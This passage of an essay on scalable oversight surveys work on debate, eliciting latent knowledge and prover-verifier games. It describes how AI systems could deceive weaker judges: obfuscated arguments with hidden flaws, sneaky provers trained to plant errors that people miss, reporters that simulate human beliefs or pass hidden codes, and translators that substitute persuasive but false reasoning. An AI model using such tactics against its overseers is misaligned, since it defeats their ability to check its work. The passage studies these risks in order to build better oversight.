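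If McGinn is right, an AI with a different kind of mind might have a correct theory that no course, however long, could teach to a person or a faithful simulation of one. The commenter's premise would be false for that theory, and a rule of refusing opaque plans would permanently exclude it.

Jerry Fodor argued more broadly in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that any mind's built-in structure limits which concepts it can acquire, so there will be thoughts that people are not equipped to think. He had argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that learning a concept means guessing what it applies to and testing the guess. The learner must already be able to express the guess, so learning never lets a mind express anything it could not already express. On this view, teaching works only for concepts that the student could in principle have put together alone.

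Fodor also argued that most everyday concepts have no definitions, so that argument may not support the idea of breaking concepts down, even for the ones people can learn. One of his examples is the verb "paint". Defining it as "cover with paint" fails because a paint factory that explodes and covers the bystanders hasn't painted them. Adding that someone must do it on purpose doesn't help, because Michelangelo deliberately covered his brush with paint and was not painting the brush. If "paint" is this hard to define, an AI that explains a resonance in familiar words may also be giving an approximation, with exceptions that could matter in the laboratory.

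The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he describes people as universal explainers, able to understand anything that anyone can explain. Part of his argument is that a general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that another computer can, given enough time and memory, and that people can use machines to add to their own speed and memory. According to Deutsch, anyone who says a truth would be beyond people even with that help is saying that part of the world has no explanation, which he compares to believing in the supernatural.

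Deutsch's claim that people are universal explainers strongly supports the premise, but it doesn't help the simulated human much. A universal explainer could understand the fortieth nested concept, but only after 3,500 years of reading. Deutsch also attributes people's universality to their ability to create new explanations, which a model with fixed weights may lack.

Donald Davidson questioned whether anyone could have grounds for calling a set of concepts untranslatable. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he argued that evidence that nobody could interpret a creature's noises would equally be evidence that the noises were not speech. An interpreter has to start by assuming that the speaker is mostly right about the world, and so could not recognize a speaker who shared none of the interpreter's concepts. Davidson also observed that writers who claim two ways of thinking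 are radically different still describe both in one language. His argument counts against an AI physics that shares no concepts with ours, but it allows for particular terms that nobody can translate yet, which an overseer still has to worry about.

Neural networks also complicate Davidson's argument, because researchers can examine a model's internal states without interpreting its outputs. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) ask whether language models use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They propose looking for internal structures that researchers can find repeatedly, that change the model's behaviour consistently when altered, and that no human label describes well. Such a structure would be evidence of an untranslated concept of the kind Davidson thought nobody could have. Whether models contain any is an open question,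 and Pierucci and colleagues point out that most existing methods look for a human concept chosen in advance, so they mainly find familiar ones.

They also compare the number of possible distinctions with the number that people can describe. A group of 40 units, each on or off, has about a trillion possible states. A property is any set of those states, so specifying an arbitrary one takes about a trillion yes-or-no answers. Almost all of these properties have no shorter description, so they cannot be taught in forty short lessons as the nested concept can. However, Pierucci and colleagues care only about distinctions that a model reliably tracks and uses. The model computes each of those, so each has a description no longer than the model itself, but how much shorter the best explanation is remains an open question.

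Vlerick and Boudry think that McGinn confuses two meanings of "understand". A person may be able to represent a correct answer, for instance by writing it down and working with it, without it ever making intuitive sense to them. Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn shows at most a limit on what we can find intuitive, and wrongly infers a limit on what we can represent. This matters for the March proposal because rerunning an experiment may require only a representation. The simulated human could calculate where a dip in the light should appear, check that it does, and still find the resonance as baffling as before.

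In *The end of science* (2020), written with the physicist Taner Edis, the two add that the limits of an unaided brain are a poor guide to what people can understand with mathematics, instruments, metaphors and each other. People can combine these aids with no obvious limit. The three therefore challenge believers in permanent mysteries to show that no possible combination would bring anyone closer to a solution.

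The challenge is reasonable as a point about science, but an overseer has to decide whether to approve a plan. Even if nobody can show that the resonance is beyond all possible tools, that is no reason to build it while the right tools are missing. If the AI supplies the tools, the overseer has to trust those too.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Even a complete breakdown into simple steps may not reveal whether a conclusion is true. Barnes and Christiano found this while testing debate, a form of oversight in which two debaters argue over a hard question before a human judge. The debaters keep splitting the question into smaller ones until they reach one the judge can settle. An honest debater should win by steering the debate towards the other's mistake. But the dishonest debater could often construct an argument that both sides knew was wrong, yet neither could find the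 error in it.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Fast tests can prove that a number has factors other than 1 and itself without finding them. A dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 has no such factors, and splits this into two claims, that none is smaller than some number X and that none is larger. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but working out which would mean getting closer to factoring the number, which nobody knows how to do in a reasonable time. Splitting each claim again only hides the error among more claims, almost all of them true.

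They don't think this particular trick would fool a judge for long, because the dishonest argument looks so different from an honest one. Their physics debates worried them more. In those debates, a dishonest debater could support a wrong answer with a plausible claim that had about a 50% chance of being true, then support that claim in the same way. After ten such claims, if they are independent, the chance that all are true is about one in a thousand. The debater can be nearly certain that the argument contains a mistake without knowing where it is. An honest argument about a complicated subject can look the same, because it is also long and depends on every step.

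An AI could break the resonance down into steps that the simulated human understands and accepts, even if the concept is empty. Checking steps at random helps only with short arguments. If an argument has a trillion steps and one is wrong, checking a million of them has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the error.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by changing who has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits the question into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true instead of attacking any of them. Alice then picks a claim where she thinks Bob's probability is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and splits that claim in turn. Her score in each round depends on the difference between Bob's earlier probability for a claim and the probability implied by his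 new estimates for its parts. She gains in proportion to that difference if she named the direction correctly, and otherwise loses the same amount. In the last round, human judgment replaces Bob's estimates.

Suppose Alice makes ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither player knows which. Bob gives each claim a 90% probability. If Alice picks one and says Bob's probability is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time. Her average gain is zero, so she no longer benefits from hiding the flaw from both players.

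Bob could abuse this freedom when all ten claims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them. He can insist that exactly one is false and that he doesn't know which. Each of his probabilities is off by only 0.1, but if he were right, the conclusion would certainly be false. The protocol therefore works for an honest Alice only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each claim flips between true and false with probability at most ε, the conclusion flips with probability at most ρ × ε.

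Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. Overturning that majority requires flipping a quarter of the supporting studies. If someone chooses that quarter at random, each supporting study flips with probability 1/4 while the conclusion flips every time, so ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies. If a conclusion depends on all ten of its claims, ρ is 10.

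Their main theorem has two parts. Completeness means that an honest prover with a correct answer can win, and soundness means that a dishonest prover cannot win on average. With d levels of splitting,

honest prover's expected reward ≥ 1 / ρᵈ⁺¹

any prover's average reward ≤ P(answer is correct) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more computation. The second bound holds even if the argument is unstable.

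Suppose an argument is shaped like the nested definition, with forty levels and two parts to each claim, both of which must be true. Then these formulas give a ρ of 2 and a guaranteed reward for the honest prover of 1/2⁴¹, or about one in two trillion. Training could need about a trillion debates to learn anything from so small a reward, which is no better than checking steps at random. The protocol does much better if each claim rests on a majority, with eight out of twelve smaller claims in its favour. With five levels, such an argument has 248,832 basic claims, but the number of debates needed grows only like 4⁵, or 1,024.

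The protocol suits conclusions supported by plenty of overlapping evidence, like many in experimental science. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that computer-checked proofs might handle the mathematical parts, where the conclusion depends on every step.

Their theorem also does not yet provide a training method. It shows that a Bob of limited size exists, but the proof constructs him using the true answers, so nobody can run the construction. The bound on his size also grows roughly eightfold with each extra claim that Alice makes in a round. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability incorrectly.

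Completeness also requires the honest prover to be able to answer every smaller question that comes up, which matters for strange concepts. Barnes and Christiano worried about an AI that knows an answer through its own concepts but finds the human-readable version of the argument as hard to follow as anyone would. If the AI knows about the resonance this way, the protocol will reject a true claim. Prover-estimator debate therefore addresses the danger of obfuscated arguments well, at least in theory, but leaves much of the alignment tax in place.

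### Asking the AI what it knows

Another approach, the main subject of *Eliciting latent knowledge*, is to skip the explanation and ask the AI directly about the things that matter. The camera-predicting AI there guards a diamond, and to predict the image it has to work out whether the diamond is safe or someone has put a picture of it in front of the camera. Christiano and colleagues want to add a reporter, a part of the system that reads the AI's internal model and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

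They would train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to label correctly, and hope that it also answers truthfully in harder ones. But at least two kinds of reporter would pass this training. A direct translator finds the part of the AI's model that corresponds to the diamond and reports what is there. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that. (The human simulator is a kind of reporter, not the simulated human that judges plans.) Both give the right answer whenever people can tell what happened, but when the camera shows a convincing fake, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If people ever mislabel an example, the human simulator also fits the training data better, for the reason Demski gave in his bridge example.

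One way to separate the two is to teach the people who write the labels. If AI assistants explain enough new science to them, they will recognise more kinds of tampering, and the human simulator will have to match their improved judgment. This resembles the March proposal and faces the same objection. The AI got its knowledge from gradient descent, the automatic process that adjusts a network's weights to improve its predictions. People may not be able to get the same knowledge through explanations and experiments with a similar amount of computation. Christiano and colleagues imagine one network that predicts how proteins fold and another that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The second could easily take far more computation to train.

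Researchers want a method that adds only a little to the cost of training the AI, since developers may otherwise choose not to use it. With so little extra spending, some of the AI's concepts may remain unexplained even if an explanation exists. The AI could then tamper with the camera through a property of transistors that no human knows about, and the human simulator would still report that all was well.

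Imitative generalization, which searches directly for the background knowledge that lets people predict best, might find those concepts more efficiently. But the best set of concepts for prediction might not include "diamond" at all. A person who adopted those concepts would predict the video perfectly but no longer know how to say whether the diamond was safe.

Christiano and colleagues then tried penalising the human simulator for being complicated or slow. The direct translator only has to look up one fact, whereas the human simulator has to reproduce a person's whole way of reasoning. But as the AI's model grows, the direct translator can become the more complicated or slower of the two. Finding a diamond is easy if the model represents the world as solid objects, but takes much more translation if it uses atoms or quantum fields, while the person's way of reasoning stays the same size.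 Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for the worst case at about 50%.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* announced 32 prizes and gave counterexamples to the main types of proposal. One popular type resembles the rerun reward. It rewards the reporter when its answers help a second AI do a task, on the theory that true answers are more useful than a person's mistaken beliefs. The counterexample is that the reporter can pass information to the second AI in a hidden code, through its choice of words or its answers to questions that people cannot check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Limiting the reporter to short answers and checking them for consistency blocks the simplest codes, but not every possible one. In DeepMind's later loan experiment, one model similarly used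 tone to tell another an applicant's nationality.

Newer tools translate a model's internal activity into text. Pierucci and colleagues describe natural language autoencoders, which describe the activity in words and then try to reconstruct it from that description alone. The quality of the reconstruction measures how much information the description preserves, which is useful to know when a concept may have no human equivalent. A good reconstruction doesn't show that a person would get the same information from the words, since a code hidden in the text could also improve it.

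Christiano and colleagues want the reporter to answer only questions that people already understand. They don't ask it to explain new concepts, and this may be the most useful part of their work for the March proposal. In their example, an AI knows about viruses, but the people asking it questions believe that bad air, or miasma, causes flu. The AI doesn't have to teach them germ theory. If a virus makes ten party guests ill, it can answer that there was miasma, since that is their word for whatever causes such outbreaks. It should answer that there was no miasma if someone poisoned the guests instead.

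A direct translator could similarly tell an overseer whether a light detector would show a dip because the film absorbed light or because someone had altered the detector, even if the overseer didn't understand the resonance. But a reporter reveals only what the AI believes. If the AI has mistaken an empty concept for a real one, an honest reporter will repeat the mistake. Such a narrow reporter would also miss subtle manipulation, because Christiano and colleagues accept "it happened by chance" as an answer when the real cause is beyond human understanding.

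### Whether people need to understand what they care about

This narrower kind of question would be enough if an argument from online discussions of alignment is right. According to this argument, people cannot have preferences about things they are unable to consider. When they seem to care about something incomprehensible, on this view, they really care about some property of it that they can understand. For example, someone may want a random number generator left alone even if they can't follow its algorithm and don't mind which number comes next. A patient who knows no biochemistry can likewise understand that a treatment would leave them unable to walk.

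The argument's proponent would rank everything by how easily people can understand and influence it. An AI should then avoid affecting people through things ranked low, unless the task requires it. This would also give a test for manipulation. It is fine if a pink car changes someone's mood because they notice it, but not if the colour affects their brain in a way they could never detect. The simulated human could approve a plan involving an opaque resonance as long as the plan's effects on things it understands were acceptable and came about in ordinary ways.

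One critic replied that human values are provisional. The critic argued that people value a friend partly because they will never fully understand the friend's mind, and value fun partly because it surprises them. The proponent answered that people still want something comprehensible, which is for the friend to go on being who they are. The critic thought this described how people act on their values in the short term, not the values themselves, which have to survive the discovery of new concepts.

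Another critic pointed out that people pursued delicious food for thousands of years without understanding chemistry or the brain. They could taste a dish and judge it, but nobody could predict from this how they would judge things very different from what they had tried. The proponent conceded that taste depends on mechanisms nobody understands, but argued that an AI can avoid killing people or tampering with their brains without settling questions of taste. This seems right for the most obvious disasters, but less certain for a technology that changes how people live.

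The first critic also doubted that an AI could keep to comprehensible means while knowing things that people don't. Someone or something has to recognise an obscure kind of influence in order to forbid it, and that may take the same concepts that the rule is supposed to exclude. The proponent wants the AI to form its concepts in a special language that makes their difficulty measurable. The critic thought that designing a language both safe and useful would mean solving nearly the whole alignment problem. The proponent largely agreed, but maintained that the ranking showed how to design such a language.

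The history of refrigeration suggests that knowing what to care about is easier than understanding what affects it. An overseer in 1930 who had to approve the first chlorofluorocarbon refrigerants could have established that they did not burn and were not poisonous, unlike several of the gases they replaced. The overseer could also have asked whether they would cause cancer, and would have wanted to prevent it. But answering that question required a concept that nobody had yet. Chemists did not work out until 1974 that chlorine from these refrigerants could destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere and let in more ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer.

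## Experiments that train models to give solutions a weaker model can check

Researchers have started with school arithmetic, training a strong model to write solutions that a far weaker model can check. The weak model stands in for a human judge, much as the simulated human does in the March proposal. Ozone chemistry in 1930 would be a harder test for any scheme that relies on explanation.

### The prover-verifier game

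Cem Anil and colleagues proposed the prover-verifier game in 2021 and tried it on toy problems. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) adapted it to large language models.

The prover is a strong model that writes a worked solution to a problem. The verifier is a small model that reads the problem and the solution and scores how likely the solution is to be correct. The prover plays two roles, depending on its instructions. In the helpful role it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly. An answer key settles which solutions are correct. Each round has three steps:

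1. Train a new verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. Hold the verifier fixed and train a new prover against it in both roles.
3. Add the new prover's solutions to the examples for the next verifier.

A trick that works in one round becomes training material for the next, so the sneaky prover has to keep finding new ones.

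The aim is a verifier and a helpful prover with the same two properties that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved for their debate protocol. Let c(x, z) be 1 if solution z to problem x ends in the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. Let v(x, z) be the verifier's score, between 0 and 1, and let h be the helpful prover. Then

completeness: c(x, h(x)) = 1 and v(x, h(x)) = 1 for every problem x

soundness: if c(x, s(x)) = 0, then v(x, s(x)) = 0, for every problem x and every prover s of the same kind as h

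A verifier needs both completeness (accepting correct solutions) and soundness (rejecting incorrect ones), so it cannot succeed by accepting or rejecting everything. No neural network meets both conditions perfectly, so the experiments test whether the verifier accepts most correct solutions and rejects most attacks from a limited set.

The prover maximises the average over all problems of

½ r(v(x, h(x)), c(x, h(x))) + ½ r(v(x, s(x)), 1 − c(x, s(x)))

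The second input to r is 1 if the solution suits the prover's role (correct when helpful, incorrect when sneaky) and 0 if it doesn't. The function r must always give a higher reward to a solution that suits the role than to one that doesn't. Among solutions that suit the role, it must give higher rewards to those with higher verifier scores. The verifier minimises its average error on an equal mix of helpful and sneaky solutions.

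The reward that worked best departs somewhat from these rules. The prover writes a batch of solutions to one problem, and the training program subtracts the batch's average score from each solution's score. Suppose four solutions score 3, 1, 0 and 0, which gives an average of 1. The first earns +2 if it suits the role and −2 if it doesn't, and the other three get −1 whether or not they suit it. A reward that followed the theory more closely did worse. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that under it the helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise style instead of correctness.

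### What the theorem guarantees

Kirchner and colleagues prove that the game is in equilibrium exactly when completeness and soundness hold. They use a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the verifier commits to a way of scoring, the prover gives its best response, and neither can gain by changing. Roughly, if some wrong solution could score above zero, the sneaky prover would switch to it, so the game would not be in equilibrium.

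The theorem does not guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium. It also assumes that the prover can produce any solution, which no trained model can. The proof assumes that the verifier makes no errors at equilibrium, so there must be a verifier that can judge every solution perfectly. A small model may be unable to do that when a solution relies on a concept it lacks. Because c depends only on the final answer, a verifier that solved every problem itself and ignored the reasoning would satisfy the theorem, even if the solutions were unreadable.

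*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) showed a further weakness in the 2021 game. Outside some restrictive assumptions, an equilibrium of the game need not be a valid proof system, or vice versa. The paper's own version penalises the verifier's worst error instead of its average error, and lets the verifier ask questions over several turns.

Theorists can prove stronger guarantees when they design the verifier's questions themselves, at least for tasks that someone can write out as a computation. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026), the verifier can return the prover to an earlier state and ask a different question without revealing what it asked before. The verifier always accepts correct outputs from an honest prover, and it accepts a wrong output from a dishonest one at most a third of the time, however much computing power that prover has. Ten independent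 runs would lower that bound to about 1 in 59,000. Kirchner and colleagues have no such bound for their trained verifier, which they could test against only a few kinds of attack.

### Arithmetic in 45 seconds

The OpenAI experiment used short, primary-school word problems. As a baseline, Kirchner and colleagues trained the prover only to reach the right answer. It became accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways, which made its solutions longer, and late in training they were largely unintelligible. People judging them under a time limit made nearly twice as many errors as they did on solutions from a less heavily trained model, according to OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where a judge is most needed.

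Later work gives mixed evidence on how general this is. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* examines the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, in 14 models. R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases and stray foreign characters into their reasoning, then gave coherent final answers. Claude models were more legible. But *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reports a rerun of the R1 test with a different hosting company, in which the average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30. No example scored above 5, whereas 29.4% had scored above 7 in the original test. Much of the gibberish may therefore have come from how the original host ran the model.

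Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found that training on correct answers can make reasoning more informative for some mixtures of training data. The improvement did not track gains in ability. They attribute it mainly to more predictable outputs and closer attention to the prompt, and found less evidence that the models relied more on the reasoning they wrote. Training for correctness alone therefore risks making reasoning illegible, but does not always do so.

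Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, without a calculator or scratch paper, to measure how legible the solutions were to people. The contractors made 15,983 judgments in total. Each saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions and worked for at most four hours, to limit practice and fatigue. They judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly as the training rounds went on. By the end of training, these solutions were as legible as those of the original prover, which had learned from human-written mathematics, and were correct considerably more often.

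Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that training the prover to satisfy a model with about a thousandth of its compute was enough to keep its writing readable, even though nobody had rewarded it for pleasing people. This is encouraging for the March proposal, since a learned judge is useful only if what satisfies it also helps real people.

However, this result depends heavily on the time limit. An adult with a few minutes can check any of these solutions, so the 45-second limit is a substitute for a gap in ability. Lacking a concept is a different handicap from lacking time. Someone who has never heard of a surface plasmon won't necessarily do better with an extra hour, and a layout that suits a hurried reader may do little for someone who doesn't know the concept.

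The helpful prover's solutions were readable, but its accuracy improved only about half as much as that of a model trained for correctness alone. Researchers call the accuracy lost by also training for legibility a "legibility tax". Kirchner and colleagues think they may have overstated this tax, because their prover had to find the answer and present it in the same text. They could also have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, while its solutions were less accurate but still readable, though they knew of no principled way to choose when to stop.

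### Errors that people miss

The sneaky prover's early solutions contained obvious blunders, but its later ones were often sound except in one place. In a problem from the third round, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, using paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. The solution adds up the room areas correctly but divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875. The remaining steps follow correctly from that wrong number, giving four gallons and $100 each. The correct answer is three gallons and $75 each.

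Kirchner and colleagues asked GPT-4 to grade small portions of such solutions. The average grade rose over the rounds, but the worst portion of each solution stayed bad. This fits the impression that the errors were becoming fewer and more isolated.

They also report that people became worse at judging sneaky solutions as training went on, but this result comes from an earlier pilot study that they call potentially flawed. Ten contractors had one minute per solution and saw the training rounds in order over about a month. Practice should have made them more accurate over that time, but fatigue should have made them less accurate, so the decline could be due to fatigue as easily as to subtler errors in the solutions. The main study avoided this problem but did not include sneaky solutions.

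So the stronger evidence from human evaluators concerns solutions by a prover trained to be correct, but the sneaky solutions matter more for a simulated human meant to guard against manipulation. If the pilot's result is real, the game improves the small verifier but also produces a model that is good at writing mistakes people overlook. Kirchner and colleagues think that model could help train critics. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that such games train a powerful system to mislead a weaker one, and that this skill could carry over to manipulating people.

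### How weak the verifier can be

In the main experiment, the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. The later training went much the same way with verifiers that had used up to about a sixtieth as much, but failed outside that range.

When the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. One prover, asked how old a girl's father was, rambled about useful notations and concluded that "he paid a total of 385 dollars". When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover stayed accurate, but its solutions were hard to read and the verifier did not become harder to fool from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a verifier can be too weak to check anything, while one that closely resembles the prover makes mistakes that the prover can easily predict. They cannot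 rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause.

Within the workable range, larger verifiers were harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues used three different rewards to train separate sneaky provers to attack the verifiers. After the initial round, no attack on verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size succeeded within 8,000 training steps. Two of the attacks kept working against a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size until the fourth round.

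A simulated human would have a fixed level of ability while the AI it judges keeps improving, so the gap between them could grow until training no longer works. Nobody knows whether the same limits apply to much stronger models, or how a gap in computing power compares with a gap in concepts. A verifier that is large enough in general might still behave like the tiny one on an unfamiliar topic.

### Rewarding only convincing solutions

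In another experiment, Kirchner and colleagues dropped the two roles and used the verifier's score as the whole reward, which is the approval reward described earlier for the March proposal. They trained the prover until it found so many convincing wrong solutions that its accuracy fell below 20%. They then added examples from throughout that training to the verifier's training data and started again.

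The verifiers generally became harder to exploit, and among those up to a hundredth of the prover's size, larger ones needed fewer rounds to do so. Some also became better at resisting unfamiliar kinds of attack, though not consistently. However, people were not significantly better at judging the resulting solutions after three rounds. That finding comes from the same flawed pilot, so it is weak evidence that rewarding approval alone doesn't help human readers. Kirchner and colleagues conclude only that they have no good evidence that it helps.

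Even here, the verifier learned from an answer key, because the researchers knew which examples were correct. A simulated human judging new physics would have no answer key to correct it, and after the first round it would face a prover that had learned to exploit it.

### Separating the solver from the translator

The legibility tax might disappear if one model solved the problem and another explained the solution. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested this approach, and Kim and Lee (2026) tried it in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They trained a solver for correctness alone, then froze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's rough work for a small verifier. In its faithful role, the translator is rewarded for convincing solutions that keep the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it is given the correct answer and must argue convincingly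 for a different one.

This needs a different definition of completeness. Kirchner and colleagues required the prover to be correct on every problem, whereas Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the solution whenever the answer is correct. A system can then count as checkable even if it sometimes gives wrong answers. Kim and Lee prove, under much the same idealised assumptions as before, that their game is in equilibrium exactly when completeness and soundness hold and the translator always keeps the solver's answer.

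On 1,024 test problems, the solver alone was right 57.0% of the time, and the solver with the translator 56.9%. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. Kim and Lee's version of the older method scored 22.3%, and the untrained base model 9.6%.

A translator should help for two reasons. First, false starts and repeated checks help a model find an answer but make its solution harder to follow, so the two goals conflict when one text is trained to serve both. Second, in the OpenAI experiment, the helpful and sneaky provers were the same network with different instructions, and the helpful one lost accuracy towards the end of each round, possibly because the sneaky one was learning to be wrong. If only the translator is trained, the solver stays frozen and cannot lose accuracy this way.

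The size of the gain is much less certain. Kim and Lee used small, older models, and their rerun of the 2024 method differed from the original in its models, prompts, training algorithm and rewards. They report the original loss as 60% accuracy instead of 80%, a much smaller gap than in their rerun. The prover in their rerun also had to write its polished solution without any rough work first. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of the loss, in which case letting the prover think before writing might recover much of it.

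They ran no test with people. They observe that the translations became shorter and better structured, but one of their examples shows why that isn't enough. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the problem asks for the total. The final faithful translation works out 42 and 126, then gives the answer as 168. The final sneaky translation works out the same two numbers but gives 126. Neither shows the addition, which is the step that separates the right answer from the wrong one.

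When the solver's answer is wrong, the faithful translator loses points if it corrects the mistake, because it must keep the solver's answer. Kim and Lee note in their proof that the faithful and sneaky translators then have the same task of making the verifier accept something false. Their practical reward gives a negative score to an unusually convincing version of a wrong answer, but an unconvincing version scores even lower, so a moderately convincing one scores highest.

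The difficulty is greater if the solution rests on a concept that the verifier lacks. The translator can either teach the concept, which brings all the problems of long lessons, or leave it out. Leaving it out is easy, because the training checks only whether the translation keeps the final answer. A translator could keep the recommendation to build the resonance device but replace the solver's actual reasons with a familiar argument that the verifier accepts. The translated plan would be easy to follow and might even be right, but the verifier's approval of the argument would be weak evidence about the plan. Kirchner and colleagues point out that some knowledge may be impossible to put into words. People easily recognise faces, for example, but cannot explain how they do it.

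### Code, single steps and proofs

Hammond and Adam-Day trained GPT-4o as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, which judged whether Python programs met their specifications. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. After eight rounds of training, the verifier did better in every form of the game than when trained alone. The largest gains, about 11%, came from Hammond and Adam-Day's own versions, in which the verifier could question the prover over several turns.

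Their smaller test with graphs, which are networks of points and links, shows how asking questions can help a weak verifier. To check whether two graphs have the same structure, the verifier can pick a random point in one and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. This takes far less skill than comparing the graphs without help. Verifiers too weak to solve the task themselves gained the most from learning to ask questions. A simulated human might likewise get more from choosing its own questions about a resonance than from reading a finished explanation.

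*SPC* (2025) applies a similar contest to individual steps. One model inserts errors into a solution, and another tries to catch them. To decide whether an altered step is wrong, a third model finishes the problem many times from that step and from the original. The altered step counts as wrong if the original leads to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the altered one never does. This method identifies wrong steps without human labels for each one, but it works only on problems where the final answer is known.

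A larger system from the Chinese company DeepSeek comes closer to doing without an answer key. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to write mathematical proofs, which often have no final answer to compare with a key. They had mathematicians score sample proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, then trained a verifier to predict the scores. They used the verifier to reward the proof-writing model, and used that model's harder proofs to train the verifier further.

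The verifier could therefore earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the correct low score while inventing the flaws it reported. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained another model to check whether the reported flaws existed. This check also let them label new proofs automatically. The verifier examined each proof many times, and the proof got full marks if no reported flaw was confirmed. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labels entirely, and its labels agreed well with those of experts. The finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human scored 90.

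This is good evidence that a learned judge can keep up with a prover that is improving beyond it, at least for a while. But Shao and colleagues aimed for rigour, not legibility to people, and their verifier was not a weaker model, since each round's proof writer started as a copy of it. Mathematicians also share a standard for what counts as a valid step, so experts could teach it to the verifier once and the verifier could apply it to new theorems. Physicists have no comparable rule for telling whether an unfamiliar concept describes anything real.

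### The missing answer key

In the arithmetic experiments, the trainers use the answer key to teach the verifier which solutions to accept and to identify wrong solutions that fool it. Without the key, they would have only the verifier's judgment, and could not distinguish a sneaky solution that fools the verifier from a helpful one. Kirchner and colleagues say that their method needs known answers and is less useful where these are hard to get. They hope that a model trained to be legible in many fields with known answers would stay legible in fields without them, but they trained on only one set of problems and did not test this.

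A check can sometimes replace an answer key if someone knows how often it catches errors. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies a person who questions an AI and may make mistakes while checking. In one example, the person tests a claimed product of large matrices by multiplying both sides of the equation by a random column of zeros and ones, which takes much less work than repeating the whole multiplication. A wrong product passes each test at most half the time, so if the person makes no mistakes, it passes five tests at most about 3% of the time. More tests catch more errors, but each also gives the person another chance to reject a correct product by mistake. Someone who carries out each test correctly 98% of the time would accept a correct product about 90% of the time after five tests and 67% of the time after twenty.

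These guarantees hold whatever the AI does, but they depend on the task's catch rate, which Zhang and colleagues say each application must justify. In their simulations, which had no justified catch rate, one model questioned another about hard science and exam questions. Answers that the questioning model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

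A new scientific concept may have neither an answer key nor a known catch rate. In 1903, nobody could have marked explanations of Wood's bands as right or wrong to train a verifier, because physicists did not find the right explanation until decades later.

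## Experiments that reward explanations others can use to repeat a result

A verifier can approve a solution without being able to use it. In other experiments, the reader must use the explanation to get a result, which may be the answer to a problem, a prediction of what the explaining model would do on a changed question, or the outcome of a published experiment. Under the March proposal, the simulated human would rerun the AI's experiments, so the closest studies are those in which AI agents replicate published research. But those studies only test the agents that do the replicating, while the studies that train a model to explain better use answers or predictions instead.

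### A teacher that already knows the answer

Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, trained a model purely to explain. The teacher receives a problem together with its correct solution and writes an explanation that leads from one to the other. A student model then reads the problem and the explanation, and the training program looks up how probable the student finds each token (a word or piece of a word) of the correct solution. The reward is

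reward = S − λK

where λ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term measures whether the student can now reach the solution:

S = average of log p + α × minimum of log p

Here p is the probability the student assigns to each token of the solution, and α is a fixed weight. The minimum makes a single highly improbable token count even when the rest of a long solution is easy to predict.

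A teacher could maximise S by copying out the answer. Suppose the problem asks for the range of x⁴ + 4x² + 4, which is every number from 4 upwards. An explanation that merely states this would make the student certain of the solution without teaching it anything. The second term therefore measures how surprising the explanation itself is:

K = average of D + α × maximum of D

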